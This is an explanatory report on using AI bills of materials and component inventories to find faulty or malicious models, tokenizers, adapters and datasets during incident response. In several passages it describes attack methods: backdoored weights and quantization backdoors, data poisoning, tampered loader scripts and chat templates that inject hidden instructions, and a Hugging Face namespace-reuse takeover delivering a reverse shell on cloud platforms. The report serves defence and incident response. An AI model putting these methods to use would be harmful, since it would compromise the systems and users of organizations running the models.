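# Using AI component inventories for vulnerability tracking and incident response

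## What is an AI component inventory, and what is it supposed to do in an incident?

An AI component inventory is an organization's record of the models, datasets and supporting software in its AI systems, and of where those systems run. It combines AI bills of materials (AI BOMs), each a machine-readable list of what one system contains. When someone reports that a component is faulty or malicious, the inventory is meant to help the security team quickly find out whether the organization uses it, and where. Security teams have kept similar lists for ordinary software for some years for the same purpose.

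AI component inventories are still new. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), through which the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies work together, published its first guidance on what an AI BOM should contain, and following it is voluntary.

### What there is to record

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that summarizes claims, and its engineers built it around a language model they downloaded for free. Most of the download is weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during training or at the end of it. The download also includes a tokenizer, the files and code that turn text into the numbered units a language model reads and turn its output back into text.

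The engineers wanted summaries in the house style, so they also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. LoRA is a common type. *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion piece published in Business Today in October 2026, argues that a LoRA adapter needs the exact base checkpoint it was trained on, and that no manifest records the pairing.

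The components also include datasets. The insurer knows one well because it consists of the insurer's own old claims. The insurer's engineers have probably never seen the others, which an outside developer used to train the base model.

The remaining parts are code. A loader script is a short program, often in the same download as the weights, that rebuilds the model in memory. Serving software then keeps the model running and answers requests. It includes a framework such as PyTorch, an inference server, drivers, and the many libraries these depend on, and it makes up most of the system by count. Business Today cites a measurement of one representative production stack of around 50 open-source projects, which pulled in about 12,000 packages and some 400 million lines of code. Any of these parts, from a tokenizer file to a whole dataset, can be called an artifact if it can be recorded as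 a component.

If the insurer had rented a model over the internet, it would hold almost none of these files, but a limited record would still be better than none. *AIBOMs* (Nigro, 2026), a column for security practitioners, advises companies in that position to record what they can see, which is the provider, the model family, the region and the version of the provider's software kit.

### Bills of materials

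A bill of materials was originally a factory's parts list. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is the equivalent for programs. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from other countries give the current official definition: "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". It is nested because a component usually has components of its own, and each of those should have its own list.

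If the insurer ran an ordinary SBOM tool over its assistant, the tool would find PyTorch and miss most of what makes the assistant an AI system. *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI* (Brown, Travers and Khlaaf) lists what such tools overlook, including raw datasets and the steps that clean and sample them, the guardrails around a model, the model's type and training settings, and the programs that convert models between formats. An AI BOM adds entries for things like these to the ordinary software list. One version is the *ML-BOM* from CycloneDX, the project behind one of the two widely used SBOM formats. Companies can keep it separate or combine it with their software and hardware lists.

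An AI BOM lists a system's components but not where the system runs. The insurer's AI BOM would be the same whether the assistant ran on one test machine or in forty branch offices. To respond to an incident, the insurer needs a full inventory, which consists of all its AI BOMs plus a link from each one to the machines and products where that system runs. Nigro's recommended entries likewise include deployment locations, along with named owners and on-call contacts.

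### Three kinds of fault

People use "vulnerability" loosely for anything wrong with an AI system, which hides a difference that matters a great deal once somebody starts searching.

The familiar case is a flaw in the software that loads or serves a model. For example, an attacker who learns of a bug in PyTorch can misuse any machine with the affected version installed. The flaw is in the package, not the model's weights, so responders can search for it by package name and version number. It normally gets a CVE identifier, which is the CVE Program's number for a single publicly disclosed vulnerability, and the maintainers eventually release a fixed version. Sometimes the fault in a package is deliberate. Business Today reports that in early 2026 attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that stole cloud credentials and access keys from those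 who installed it. Responders can search for a tampered release in the same way.

A malicious artifact is a model, tokenizer or script that somebody made in order to do harm. Some run hostile code. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, executed an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Others have a backdoor in their weights, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored checkpoint need not contain any hostile code for a scanner to find, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting the weights. Neither kind has a patch, so the team has to remove the artifact and then work out what it has already done.

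Brown and colleagues describe three more difficult cases. Some models include custom code in their layers, where an attacker can hide instructions. An attacker who controls part of a running system can load new weights into it, so the list made at installation no longer matches what is running. Attackers can also use quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, to introduce a backdoor, and companies routinely quantize models.

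A poisoned dataset contains examples that someone added to corrupt the models trained on it. By the time anyone notices, the dataset may no longer be on any machine the company runs, and deleting it would not repair the models, because its effect is in their weights. The team must find out which models were trained on the data and which further models came from those, and other organizations usually hold that information. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker can even poison a model through the order in which it receives its training data, which a list of components does not capture.

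Training data can also be contaminated without deliberate poisoning. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. As with deliberate poisoning, responders need to find out who trained on the dataset. Business Today calls the set of generators derived from it "unknowable", which may be too pessimistic but fairly describes the situation for anyone without records at the time.

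### From a warning to an action

Between the announcement of a fault and a repaired system lie six steps, and different people usually carry them out.

1. Someone discloses the fault. Ideally this takes the form of an advisory, a published warning that names the fault and what it affects. If a hosting site deletes a malicious model and tells nobody, no search begins.
2. Someone names the artifact, precisely enough for a computer to match. "A bad model on Hugging Face" will not do.
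3. The security team matches that name against its records.
4. The team follows the matching records to running systems. This is where an inventory does more than a folder of parts lists.
5. Someone decides whether each system is affected. A server can contain a flawed library and never call the flawed function. (Suppliers can publish this judgement in machine-readable form as a VEX statement.)
6. Someone acts: installs the fix, pulls the model, changes the stolen passwords, retrains.

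A break at any link makes the search fail, often without any sign of failure. Suppose the insurer's engineer saved the downloaded model as "claims-base-2" and recorded it under that name. When an advisory appears under the original name, the team's query returns nothing, just as it would at an unaffected company. An empty result is therefore reassuring only if the team has reason to trust the earlier links.

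An inventory covers only a small part of this chain, and the agencies that publish the guidance acknowledge that it has limits. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that an AI BOM "by itself is not sufficient" and has to connect to scanners, vulnerability management tools and security advisories. CISA likewise says that SBOMs on their own are only data.

### The case for AI BOMs as a response tool

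The argument comes from ordinary software, especially from the case of Log4j, a free logging library used in thousands of other programs. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw in Log4j that let attackers take over machines running it. There was no list of where the library was in use, and one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Advocates of software bills of materials (SBOMs) said that if every product had one, a database query would have shown which products contained Log4j.

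Organizations with SBOMs should have been able to use them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having done so. It blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation. (FedScoop's *DHS board* reported this as a finding about all of the nearly 80 organizations the Board canvassed, which is broader than what the Board wrote.) The Board also found that the organizations that responded best understood their own use of Log4j and had mature ways of managing their assets. Log4j is therefore decent evidence that knowing what you run helps, but it gives little reason to think the SBOMs of 2021 supplied that knowledge.

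The US Army was early in applying the idea to AI. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, told a conference in August 2023 that "AI BOMs are critical for us" (C4ISRNET, *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials*, 2023). That October, the US Army's *Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023) asked companies how to automate such lists for Project Linchpin, its programme for putting AI into intelligence and electronic warfare systems. DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative* gives the proposed contents as an SBOM, a description of the model and its training, and the "lineage and pedigree of the data". Bang said he hoped to rule out "Trojan triggers" and "poisoned datasets". The Log4j incident had not tested whether inventories could help with such faults in models and data.

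The security firm Trail of Bits published its answer in February 2024. In Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, the firm puts the goal as letting those who supply and use AI models "effectively address supply chain vulnerabilities". Brown and colleagues, who wrote the full reply, were optimistic about the precedent. SBOM tools, including two of the firm's own, were "now paying dividends", they wrote, and were speeding up the defence against newly discovered flaws. A firm that builds such tools would think so, but it did not oversell the AI version. The reply warns strongly against treating AI systems as just another kind of software, and the obstacles it names are large:

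- There was no adequate database of weaknesses in models and data pipelines, so a perfect AI BOM would have had little to match against.
- The proposed list did not cover models that a company rents from a provider.
- Practical tools for tracing where data came from were "still years away".
- Writing an AI BOM by hand would cost too much for all but trivial systems. Building tools to automate the work would take $2 million to $4 million, and a weakness database about as much again.

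The Army never found out whether AI BOMs worked. At a Pentagon briefing in April 2024, Bang said the service would ask contractors for a short summary card instead, as reported by Breaking Defense and in C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024). Companies had objected that the full list would expose their intellectual property. Their objection makes it harder to get AI BOMs from suppliers, but it doesn't show whether AI BOMs would help in an incident.

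Claims about what these inventories can do have since become bolder. Nigro, the security officer at Medecision, wrote in June 2026 that AI BOMs are "no longer optional". In her first scenario, somebody announces a critical vulnerability in PyTorch, and the team immediately queries its AI BOMs, finds every affected deployment and patches the most exposed ones first. She also argues that a team dealing with a poisoned dataset needs to know exactly where a model "or its derivatives" is deployed. The following month, CISA wrote about software in general that organizations with SBOMs respond to a new vulnerability significantly faster than those without, but it gave no figure.

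Nigro's scenarios are illustrations; she does not report an incident in which a team took these steps. The scenarios also require very different records. A company responding to the PyTorch flaw needs to know which version is installed on its own machines, but to respond to the poisoned dataset it needs to know what data someone outside the company trained a model on two years ago, and what others then built from that model. PyTorch has version numbers and maintainers who issue warnings, while a checkpoint uploaded under a nickname may have neither. It is therefore an open question whether the promise holds for models and data.

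## What must a record contain for an affected model, tokenizer, adapter or dataset to be found?

A security team can find an affected component only if its records have an entry for that component, an identifier that the warning also uses, and a link to the systems that depend on it. Package managers supply most of this automatically for ordinary libraries, but for models and datasets somebody has to decide what gets an entry, and the two main formats leave much of that decision open.

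### The fields that a search depends on

In CycloneDX 1.7, the version that Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines, a bill of materials consists mainly of components. Each component has a type. A model is a `machine-learning-model`, a dataset is `data`, a package such as PyTorch is a `library`, and any single file can be a `file`. These fields matter most to someone searching:

- `purl` holds a package URL, a standard string that names a component by its place of publication and its version.
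- `hashes` holds content hashes, short values that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing any byte changes the hash.
- `pedigree` lists what a component came from, such as the model that somebody fine-tuned to make it.
- `modelCard` describes a model and can point to the entries for its training datasets.
- `dependencies` links each component to the ones it needs, so a team can work its way from a bad file up to the application.
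- `services` lists outside systems that the application calls over a network. A rented model belongs here, with an address but no files to hash.
- `compositions` records whether each list is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness.

OWASP, the security foundation behind CycloneDX, published its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* in March 2026. The guide includes an example entry for Alibaba's Qwen-7B model on Hugging Face. Models often lack the version numbers that software packages have, so the entry uses the commit hash, a long code that identifies one exact state of the repository, as both the version and the last part of the purl.

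Tokenizers, chat templates and adapters have no component type of their own. (A chat template is a short text with placeholders that arranges a conversation into the single string a model reads.) CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* instead offers named properties that can label a component as a tokenizer or a template, but its tables and examples disagree. The table requires the tokenizer label to be true or false, but an example sets it to "LLMTokenizer". The property for the tuning method is `tune_method` in the table and `tuning_method` in the example below it. A search for components with the tokenizer label set to `true` would miss a record copied from the example.

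SPDX 3, the current generation of the other widely used format, stores more of this information as links between entries. Its AI profile adds a package class for models, and its Dataset profile adds one for datasets. Both inherit the ordinary package fields, including a package URL and hashes. A relationship named `trainedOn` connects a model to a dataset, whereas CycloneDX puts a reference to the dataset inside the model card. Many other fields in the two profiles, such as a model's energy consumption or a dataset's known biases, describe a component but don't help anyone find it.

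### A record for one assistant

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example also runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions. Its engineers downloaded a base model and trained a LoRA adapter on old support chats to get the tone right. They run both with a common serving library, and they ship the assistant as a container image, a packaged copy of a program that servers can start directly. A usable CycloneDX record would have entries like these, with invented names and shortened hashes:

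| Entry | Type | Identifier | Hash | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant 2.4 | `application` | Product name and version | `e81b…` (container image) | Depends on the base model, the adapter and the serving library |
| Base model repository | `machine-learning-model` | purl ending in commit `3f9c…` | None | Contains the next four entries |
| Weights | `file` | File name | `91ab…` | Part of the base model |
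| Tokenizer | `file` | File name | `c07e…` | Part of the base model |
| Chat template | `file` | File name | `5d12…` | Part of the base model |
| Loader script | `file` | File name | `48f3…` | Part of the base model |
| Adapter "support-tone" | `machine-learning-model` | Internal ID | `d36f…` | Depends on the weights; its model card points to the dataset |
| Dataset "support-chats-3" | `data` | Internal ID | `7a90…` | Its pedigree names "open-helpdesk", a public dataset |
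| Serving library | `library` | purl with version number | `b2c4…` | None |

### Four searches

A warning about the checkpoint might give a repository and commit, which the team matches against `purl`, or a hash of the weights, which it matches against `hashes`. The team then follows the dependency links from the matching record up to the support assistant. If the engineers left the commit out of the purl, the team has to check each system that uses any revision of that repository. If they recorded neither field, the team can search only by name and will miss a renamed copy like "claims-base-2".

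A tokenizer file is harder to find, because only a hash on the file's own entry identifies it reliably. A great many models come with a file called `tokenizer.json`, so the file name is little help. If the record has a single entry for the whole repository, a search for the file's hash returns nothing, even though the assistant loads that file every time it starts.

An adapter also needs its own entry. CycloneDX's tuning property can have the value `lora`, but that gives only the method. A team with only that value would find every model tuned with LoRA and couldn't tell which ones used the bad adapter. The link from the adapter to the weights is also worth recording. According to Business Today, no manifest records this pairing. CycloneDX has a place for it, but an engineer has to fill it in.

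The dataset search follows the longest path. A warning about "open-helpdesk" matches the pedigree of "support-chats-3", the adapter's model card points to "support-chats-3", and the assistant depends on the adapter. If any of those links is missing, the search does not find the assistant.

A worse problem is that the insurer doesn't know what data the base model was trained on. The engineers can mark that part of the record as unknown under `compositions`. If a search for an affected dataset then finds nothing, the team knows that it can't rule out exposure and has to ask the model's developer.

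### Why one entry for "the model" is too coarse

When people list a model as a component, they usually mean a whole repository. OWASP says this typically contains weights in various formats, configuration files, tokenizers, prompt templates and Python code, and recommends treating them as one package where possible. That works well when a warning gives a repository and a commit, because the commit identifies the exact version of every file, but it works badly when the harm is in one file and the weights are unchanged from the developer's release.

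An attacker can tamper with several such files. A tampered loader script can steal passwords from the server while loading genuine weights. An altered chat template can insert an instruction to the model into every conversation without the customer seeing it. Changing an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary could swap one word for another in everything the assistant writes. In each case the hash of the weights still matches the original, so a team that had recorded only that hash would conclude that its model was genuine.

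A repository entry also misses changes made after the download. If an employee edits the chat template on the insurer's own server, the purl and commit in the record stay the same. Searching by repository can also miss copies of a file, because people who fine-tune a model usually publish the result with a copy of the base model's tokenizer. One bad tokenizer file could therefore be in many repositories with different names, but a search by hash would find all the exact copies.

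Coarse entries can also cause false alarms. Qwen3-8B-GGUF, a repository in OWASP's guide, holds several quantized versions of the same model in separate files, and the guide shows how to give each file an entry. If only one file had a backdoor, a company with repository-level records would have to investigate every system that used any of them. This wastes time but is much less dangerous than missing an affected system.

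In CycloneDX, an author can record a chat template as a component or paste its text into a property of the tokenizer. A pasted template has no hash of its own, so a team searching for an affected template has to compare the text.

It makes sense to keep one entry for the repository, for warnings that name it, and one for each file the system loads. This adds entries, but a program can compute and enter the hashes.

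### What was built and what is running

The record in the table describes what the engineers assembled on a particular day. CISA now asks authors to state whether they made an SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program. A tool that reads source code lists the components the engineers specified, and a tool that examines the finished package lists the components it contains, but neither can show what the server loads later.

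That gap can be wide for AI systems. A server may download its weights when it starts, or load a new adapter while it is running. Hugging Face lets users request a repository by commit, tag or branch, and the contents of a branch change whenever its owner uploads a change to it. If the insurer's server requests the main branch, a restart can bring in different files even though the assistant has had no new release and therefore has no new bill of materials.

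CycloneDX has a separate document type for running systems, the operations bill of materials. Ecma International describes it as a full inventory of a runtime environment, from hardware and operating system to applications and their configuration. To help in a search, it must link to the record of what the engineers built. Every CycloneDX document can have a serial number and a version, and a reference called a BOM-Link uses them to point to the document or to a single entry inside it. When the insurer starts the assistant in a branch office, its deployment system could store the BOM-Link with the machine's name and the container image's hash. The team could then trace a bad tokenizer's hash to the record and then to the machines.

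The hash of a container image covers only what is inside the image. If the server fetches weights separately, it also needs to log the hashes of the files it loaded.

To keep these records current, CISA asks for a new SBOM with every version or update and prompt correction of errors. It concedes that software run by a provider in the cloud changes so often that delivering an SBOM for each change could overwhelm both provider and customer. A rented model would present the same difficulty.

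Ecma International's rule is to raise a document's version number by one at each change and to use the newest of the documents that share a serial number. The newest version is the right one for checking whether the insurer is affected today, but in an incident the team also needs to know what was running in March, when the malicious file was online. So it has to keep the old versions, along with the dates when each was in service.

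### A test of automatic recording

Few people will maintain such records by hand. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to write them automatically. They designed it for trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records.

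The software extends CycloneDX 1.5, an older version, and observes each analysis before the model loads, during the run and after the run finishes. It first lists the installed packages. During the run, it intercepts the loading of libraries and models, which catches components that are not in any package list. It hashes the model file, the container and the results so that an auditor can later check which model produced which output. Finally, it looks up every software dependency in two public vulnerability databases.

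In 17 workflows, the tool recorded 6,520 software components and matched 181 distinct vulnerabilities to them. Radanliev and colleagues report a precision of 96.2% and recall of 91.4%, so about one match in 26 was wrong and the tool missed about one vulnerability in twelve. Most of the misses came from undocumented dependencies and from ambiguous version numbers in older containers. The average time an analyst spent on each check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

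These results are useful for ordinary software but provide little evidence about models and data, because all 181 matches concern software packages, and Radanliev and colleagues report no search for a malicious model or a poisoned dataset. They argue that recording where data came from "supports post-incident forensics", but they didn't test this. The standard workflow in their evaluation predicted cancer outcomes with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, so it had no tokenizer or LoRA adapter to find. They ran the tests under controlled conditions, largely by replaying workflows, and left everyday use for later study.

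Their published template gives the model the type `ai-model`, which is not a CycloneDX type, and stores the training dataset as a line of text instead of a CycloneDX `data` entry. Their validation program accepts this because it only checks that the type is text. A tool that searched the resulting records for `machine-learning-model` entries would not find the model.

### What government guidance asks for

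The most detailed government list comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. Its model and dataset elements cover much of the information needed for the searches above. Each model should have at least one machine-readable identifier, such as a purl, as well as a version, a producer and a hash. Its description can include the model it came from and any known derivatives. Each dataset should have an identifier, a hash and a description of its origin, including any other dataset it largely derives from.

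The guidance covers tokenizers and adapters much less well. It mentions tokenizers only as an example of how a model's input is prepared, and there it asks for "the type of tokenizer", which is the same for a genuine tokenizer file and a tampered copy. It has no element for adapters. The hash element can hold hashes of "other model related artifacts" besides the weights, so an author could include the tokenizer and adapter there, but can also follow the guidance without doing so.

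CISA said in 2023 that AI models and their dependencies, "including data", should be in SBOMs (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). But CISA's minimum elements of July 2026 add no fields for AI. The document applies to all software, including AI, and refers readers to the G7 text for anything more.

Two of CISA's general rules fit AI systems poorly. The first allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, which usually includes weights, tokenizer vocabularies and datasets. Under the second, recipients should be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. An insurer relying on the second rule would wrongly conclude that it was safe from a vulnerability in its tokenizer file if the SBOM left that file out. It helps that CISA also asks SBOM authors to state which required information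 they don't know and which they are withholding.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the G7 work jointly with Italy's agency. The work began with BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set out the idea before the detailed list existed. BSI also has its own technical guideline for software in general, whose required fields have included a component's actual file name and properties for executables and archives since September 2024. Such fields encourage authors to record individual files, which is the level of detail needed to find an affected tokenizer.

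None of the agencies' lists treats incident response as its main purpose. The G7 text describes the information as useful for tracking vulnerabilities and weaknesses and for reducing risk. It never mentions incident response, though it gives "incident resolution time" as an example of a performance measure. CISA also bases its case on vulnerability management. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI's announcement of the G7 guidance, goes furthest. It claims that these records reduce response times to "vulnerabilities and security breaches", but cites no case or figure. The G7 list has no element for where a customer runs a system or when each version was in service there, so a response team would have to record both itself.

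## How is a model named so that a warning matches the right copy?

A model can have a repository name, a commit hash, a package URL and a separate hash for each of its files. The US vulnerability database also has its own naming scheme. These identifiers refer to slightly different things, so two people can correctly identify the same model with identifiers that don't match.

### Author and model name

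People usually refer to a model on Hugging Face by its author's name and its own name, for example `AIOrg/Translator_v1`, and developers put the same string in their code to download it. Two authors can't have the same name at the same time, so the string identifies a single place on the site. It doesn't reliably identify a particular copy of the model, because the owner can replace the files in that place, and in some cases a stranger can take over the place itself.

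*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, shows how such a takeover works. The researchers found that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the author's name. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as the old one, and programs that requested the old model would receive the new one.

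Whether users notice depends on how the original author left. If the author simply deleted the account, requests for the model fail with a 404 ("not found") error until somebody else takes the name. If the author first transferred the model to another account, for example because one company bought another, Hugging Face uses a 307 code to redirect requests from the old name to the new location, so the old name keeps working. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

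Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI has a catalog called Model Garden, from which customers can deploy many Hugging Face models. It listed several models as verified for deployment even though their authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, which had limited access within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the endpoint serving the model, and through them initial access to the customer's Azure environment.

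They also found the weakness on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and on GitHub. Kaggle offered thousands of models from Hugging Face, and several had names that anyone could register. Thousands of open-source projects on GitHub referred to such names, sometimes only as the default value of a setting.

The method worked on both platforms in demonstrations by a firm that sells security assessments, but the study reports no criminal use of it. Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalog daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks their deployment. The scan could still miss a name that changes owner between checks. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

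An inventory that records only names therefore can't show which files a system received. Suppose the insurer's record for a translation model contains just `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. The author deletes the `AIOrg` account in March, an attacker registers the same name in May, and a warning about `AIOrg/Translator_v1` comes out in June. The record matches the warning, but the team can't tell whether the server has the harmless files from January or the attacker's files from May. If the engineers deployed the model from a cloud catalog, the record may contain only the catalog's name for it, and a search for the name in the warning might return nothing.

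### Name plus commit

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to pin each model to a specific commit in their code. They also recommend keeping a checked copy of important models in the company's own storage and scanning code, including comments and default settings, for references to models.

Pinning works because Git, the version control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, computes the commit hash from the contents of the files and the history before them. An attacker who takes over a name can't in practice give different files the old commit hash. A program that requests the old commit gets an error, or the original files if the new owner has copied the old history. Recording the commit hash also lets the team tell January's files from May's.

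The drawback is that a commit covers the whole repository. If the owner corrects a typo in the model's description, the repository gets a new commit even though the weights are the same. Harmful weights that stay online through five such corrections are in six commits, and a warning that lists only one will miss companies that downloaded any of the other five. Whoever writes the warning has to list all six, which is much harder once the repository and its history are gone.

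### Package URLs

A package URL, or purl, combines the name and the commit. It became an official standard with Ecma International's *ECMA 427* (2025). In Ecma International's *Package-URL specification*, the string has seven parts, and only the scheme, type and name are compulsory for every purl:

`scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`

The scheme is always `pkg`. The type gives the place of publication, and each type has its own rules for the remaining parts. For the `huggingface` type, according to Package-URL's *PURL TYPES*, the namespace is the author, the name is the model repository, and the version is the commit hash. Without its optional qualifier, one of the examples is:

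`pkg:huggingface/microsoft/deberta-v3-base@559062ad13d311b87b2c455e67dcd5f1c8f65111`

The author and model name in a Hugging Face purl are case sensitive, whereas GitHub purls must be in lowercase. An inventory tool that lowercases every purl would therefore corrupt some of its Hugging Face entries. If DentalAI transfers a model to Dentalligence, an old record and a new warning may also fail to match because their purls list different authors, even if the commit is the same.

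The version is also optional in a purl, so a valid purl can be no more precise than a bare name. Even with the commit, the purl normally identifies a whole repository. A user pointed out to Package-URL that one repository may hold the same model in separate files for PyTorch, TensorFlow and other software, and that the `huggingface` type had no way to tell these apart, and suggested a qualifier for the format. The general syntax has a subpath, which can point to a file inside a package, but a search will match on it only if the warning and the record both include it.

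Other types suit models that don't come directly from Hugging Face. A company that registers its own models in MLflow, a widely used tool for managing them, can use the `mlflow` type with the model's name, its version number and the address of the company's server. The `oci` type covers files in container registries and uses a SHA-256 hash, computed from the artifact's contents, as the version. The `generic` type, a last resort, can include a checksum. The `huggingface` definition in *PURL TYPES* covers model repositories and doesn't mention datasets, which have their own area on Hugging Face.

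CVE records had no proper field for a purl until the CVE Program (2025) added one in October 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that a survey by one of its working groups had found purls were the new type of data people wanted most. One of the main aims of the proposal to add the field was to link CVE records to SBOMs.

The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) explain that purls in this field are optional, need another identifier alongside them, and can't contain a version. For a Hugging Face model the version is the commit, so the commit has to go elsewhere in the record, and a tool must combine it with the purl before comparing the result with the insurer's purl. A range of versions is harder to match because commit hashes have no visible order. A tool can tell from the version numbers that PyTorch 2.3 comes before 2.6, but it needs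 the repository's history to sort two commits.

It is also uncertain how many records will contain purls. At the workshop, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco presented a scorecard on which more than 85% of the organizations that write CVE records supplied full severity scores and weakness types, but fewer supplied software identifiers.

### CPE names

The US National Vulnerability Database adds its own identifiers to CVE records, and many vulnerability scanners depend on them. These are CPE names (for Common Platform Enumeration), made up of fields for the vendor, product, version and a few other details. An invented example is:

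`cpe:2.3:a:examplecorp:modelserver:1.4:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

The `a` means the product is an application, and an asterisk means any value. At the CVE Program's workshop, CPE names were described as best for commercial software, purls as best for open-source software, and the two as complementary. A CPE name works well enough for a serving program with a known maker and numbered releases. It works poorly for a checkpoint uploaded under a nickname, because there may be no agreed vendor or version to enter, and the format has no field for a repository's address or a file's hash.

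Many CVE records never receive a CPE name. A commentator in Energy Central's *A big step forward for CVE* estimates that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has added them to only about half of new records since February 2024. A search for a product by its CPE name would then find, on average, about half of its recently reported vulnerabilities, with no notice that the rest exist. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, stopped trying to add such details to every record. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST will now add the details only for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit or that affect critical software or software used by federal agencies. It marks the others "Not Scheduled". Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* calls this bad news for organizations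 whose scanning relies on CPE names. Tenable sells scanners, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point follows from NIST's decision.

Purls can't take over yet. The Energy Central commentator notes that a purl in a CVE record is of little use unless a database lets people enter a purl and see which vulnerabilities affect it.

### File hashes

A content hash doesn't depend on a file's name or location, so it can identify a renamed copy such as "claims-base-2". It also works without a shared registry, and even if the original author no longer has an account.

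Hashes are also easy to defeat because they can't show that two files are nearly the same. An attacker can change one byte of descriptive text in a weights file and upload it again, and the old hash will no longer match, although the model behaves exactly as before. Quantizing a model or converting it to another format also rewrites the file, so the old hash won't match the new file.

Developers usually split large models into several weights files, each with its own hash, so a warning should list every hash. It should also name the hash algorithm, since a search for a SHA-256 hash won't find a record that contains only a different type of hash. Someone also has to compute the hash while the file is still available. If the insurer didn't record it at download and has since deleted the model, it can't check a later warning that gives only a hash.

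### One harmful checkpoint in six forms

Suppose someone publishes `acme/summarizer`, a model with a backdoor in its weights. A warning about it gives the model's name, the commit and the SHA-256 hash of the main weights file. Six companies each run a different form of the model, and each has recorded the name, the commit and the hash of the weights it loads.

The first company has the original revision. The second has a later revision, in which the owner replaced the weights with clean ones. The third uses a mirror on another site, a complete Git copy with the same name and history. The fourth has the original weights from a repository that somebody else created under a new name. The fifth has a quantized copy, also from someone else's repository. The sixth uses the original repository and commit but loads a second file, which stores the same weights in another format.

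The table assumes that the backdoor survives quantization and conversion, which isn't guaranteed. Five of the six companies are then affected.

| Form of the checkpoint | Affected? | Name | Name plus commit | File hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original revision | Yes | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Later clean revision | No | False alarm | No match (correct) | No match (correct) |
| Identical mirror | Yes | Hit | Hit | Hit |
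| Renamed copy | Yes | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Quantized copy | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Other file format | Yes | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Total | 5 affected | 3 hits, 2 misses, 1 false alarm | 3 hits, 2 misses | 3 hits, 2 misses |

Searching by name plus commit, rather than name alone, removes the false alarm and still finds three of the five affected companies. Searching by file hash also finds three, but it finds the renamed copy and misses the converted file. A team that runs both searches finds four of the five. None of the keys matches the quantized copy.

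The result depends on how people made the copies. If the owner of the mirror had re-uploaded the files instead of copying the Git history, the mirror would have a new commit, and name plus commit would not match it. If someone had published the converted file in a separate repository under another name, none of the three keys would match it. But a warning that listed the hash of every weights file in the original repository would match the converted file.

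Searching by name alone is still useful because it is the only search that works on a record with no commit or hash, and it can find revisions that the warning's author overlooked. A match on a clean revision is also worth checking, because the company may have run the harmful one earlier. A match by name is best treated as a lead to be confirmed with a commit or a hash.

### Tracing a copy to its source

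Ordinary software has a similar problem, because vendors ship open-source components inside products with other names. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum about this and other difficulties on 30 July 2026. The main subject was the increase in vulnerability reports produced with the help of AI tools. Some participants described ten times as many reports as before, or more. With so many reports, a team doesn't have hours to work out by hand which product each one concerns.

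Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, which builds commercial products from open-source software, told a forum that matching is difficult because a single upstream component can end up in several products, its name varies from place to place, and identifiers are often incomplete. When the data are poor, automatic matching produces false positives that staff must sort out by hand, and customers can't tell whether a vulnerability affects them. Olandt suggested putting the purl of the upstream source into the SBOM of the finished product and searching for that purl directly. The forum ended without clear agreement on broader changes to the CVE Program.

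The discussion was about software products, but the method should also work for models. If the engineer who quantizes `acme/summarizer` records the original's purl and commit as the source of the new file, a search for the original would find the quantized copy, the only one still missed, even though its name, commit and hash are all different. CycloneDX's `pedigree` field can store this information.

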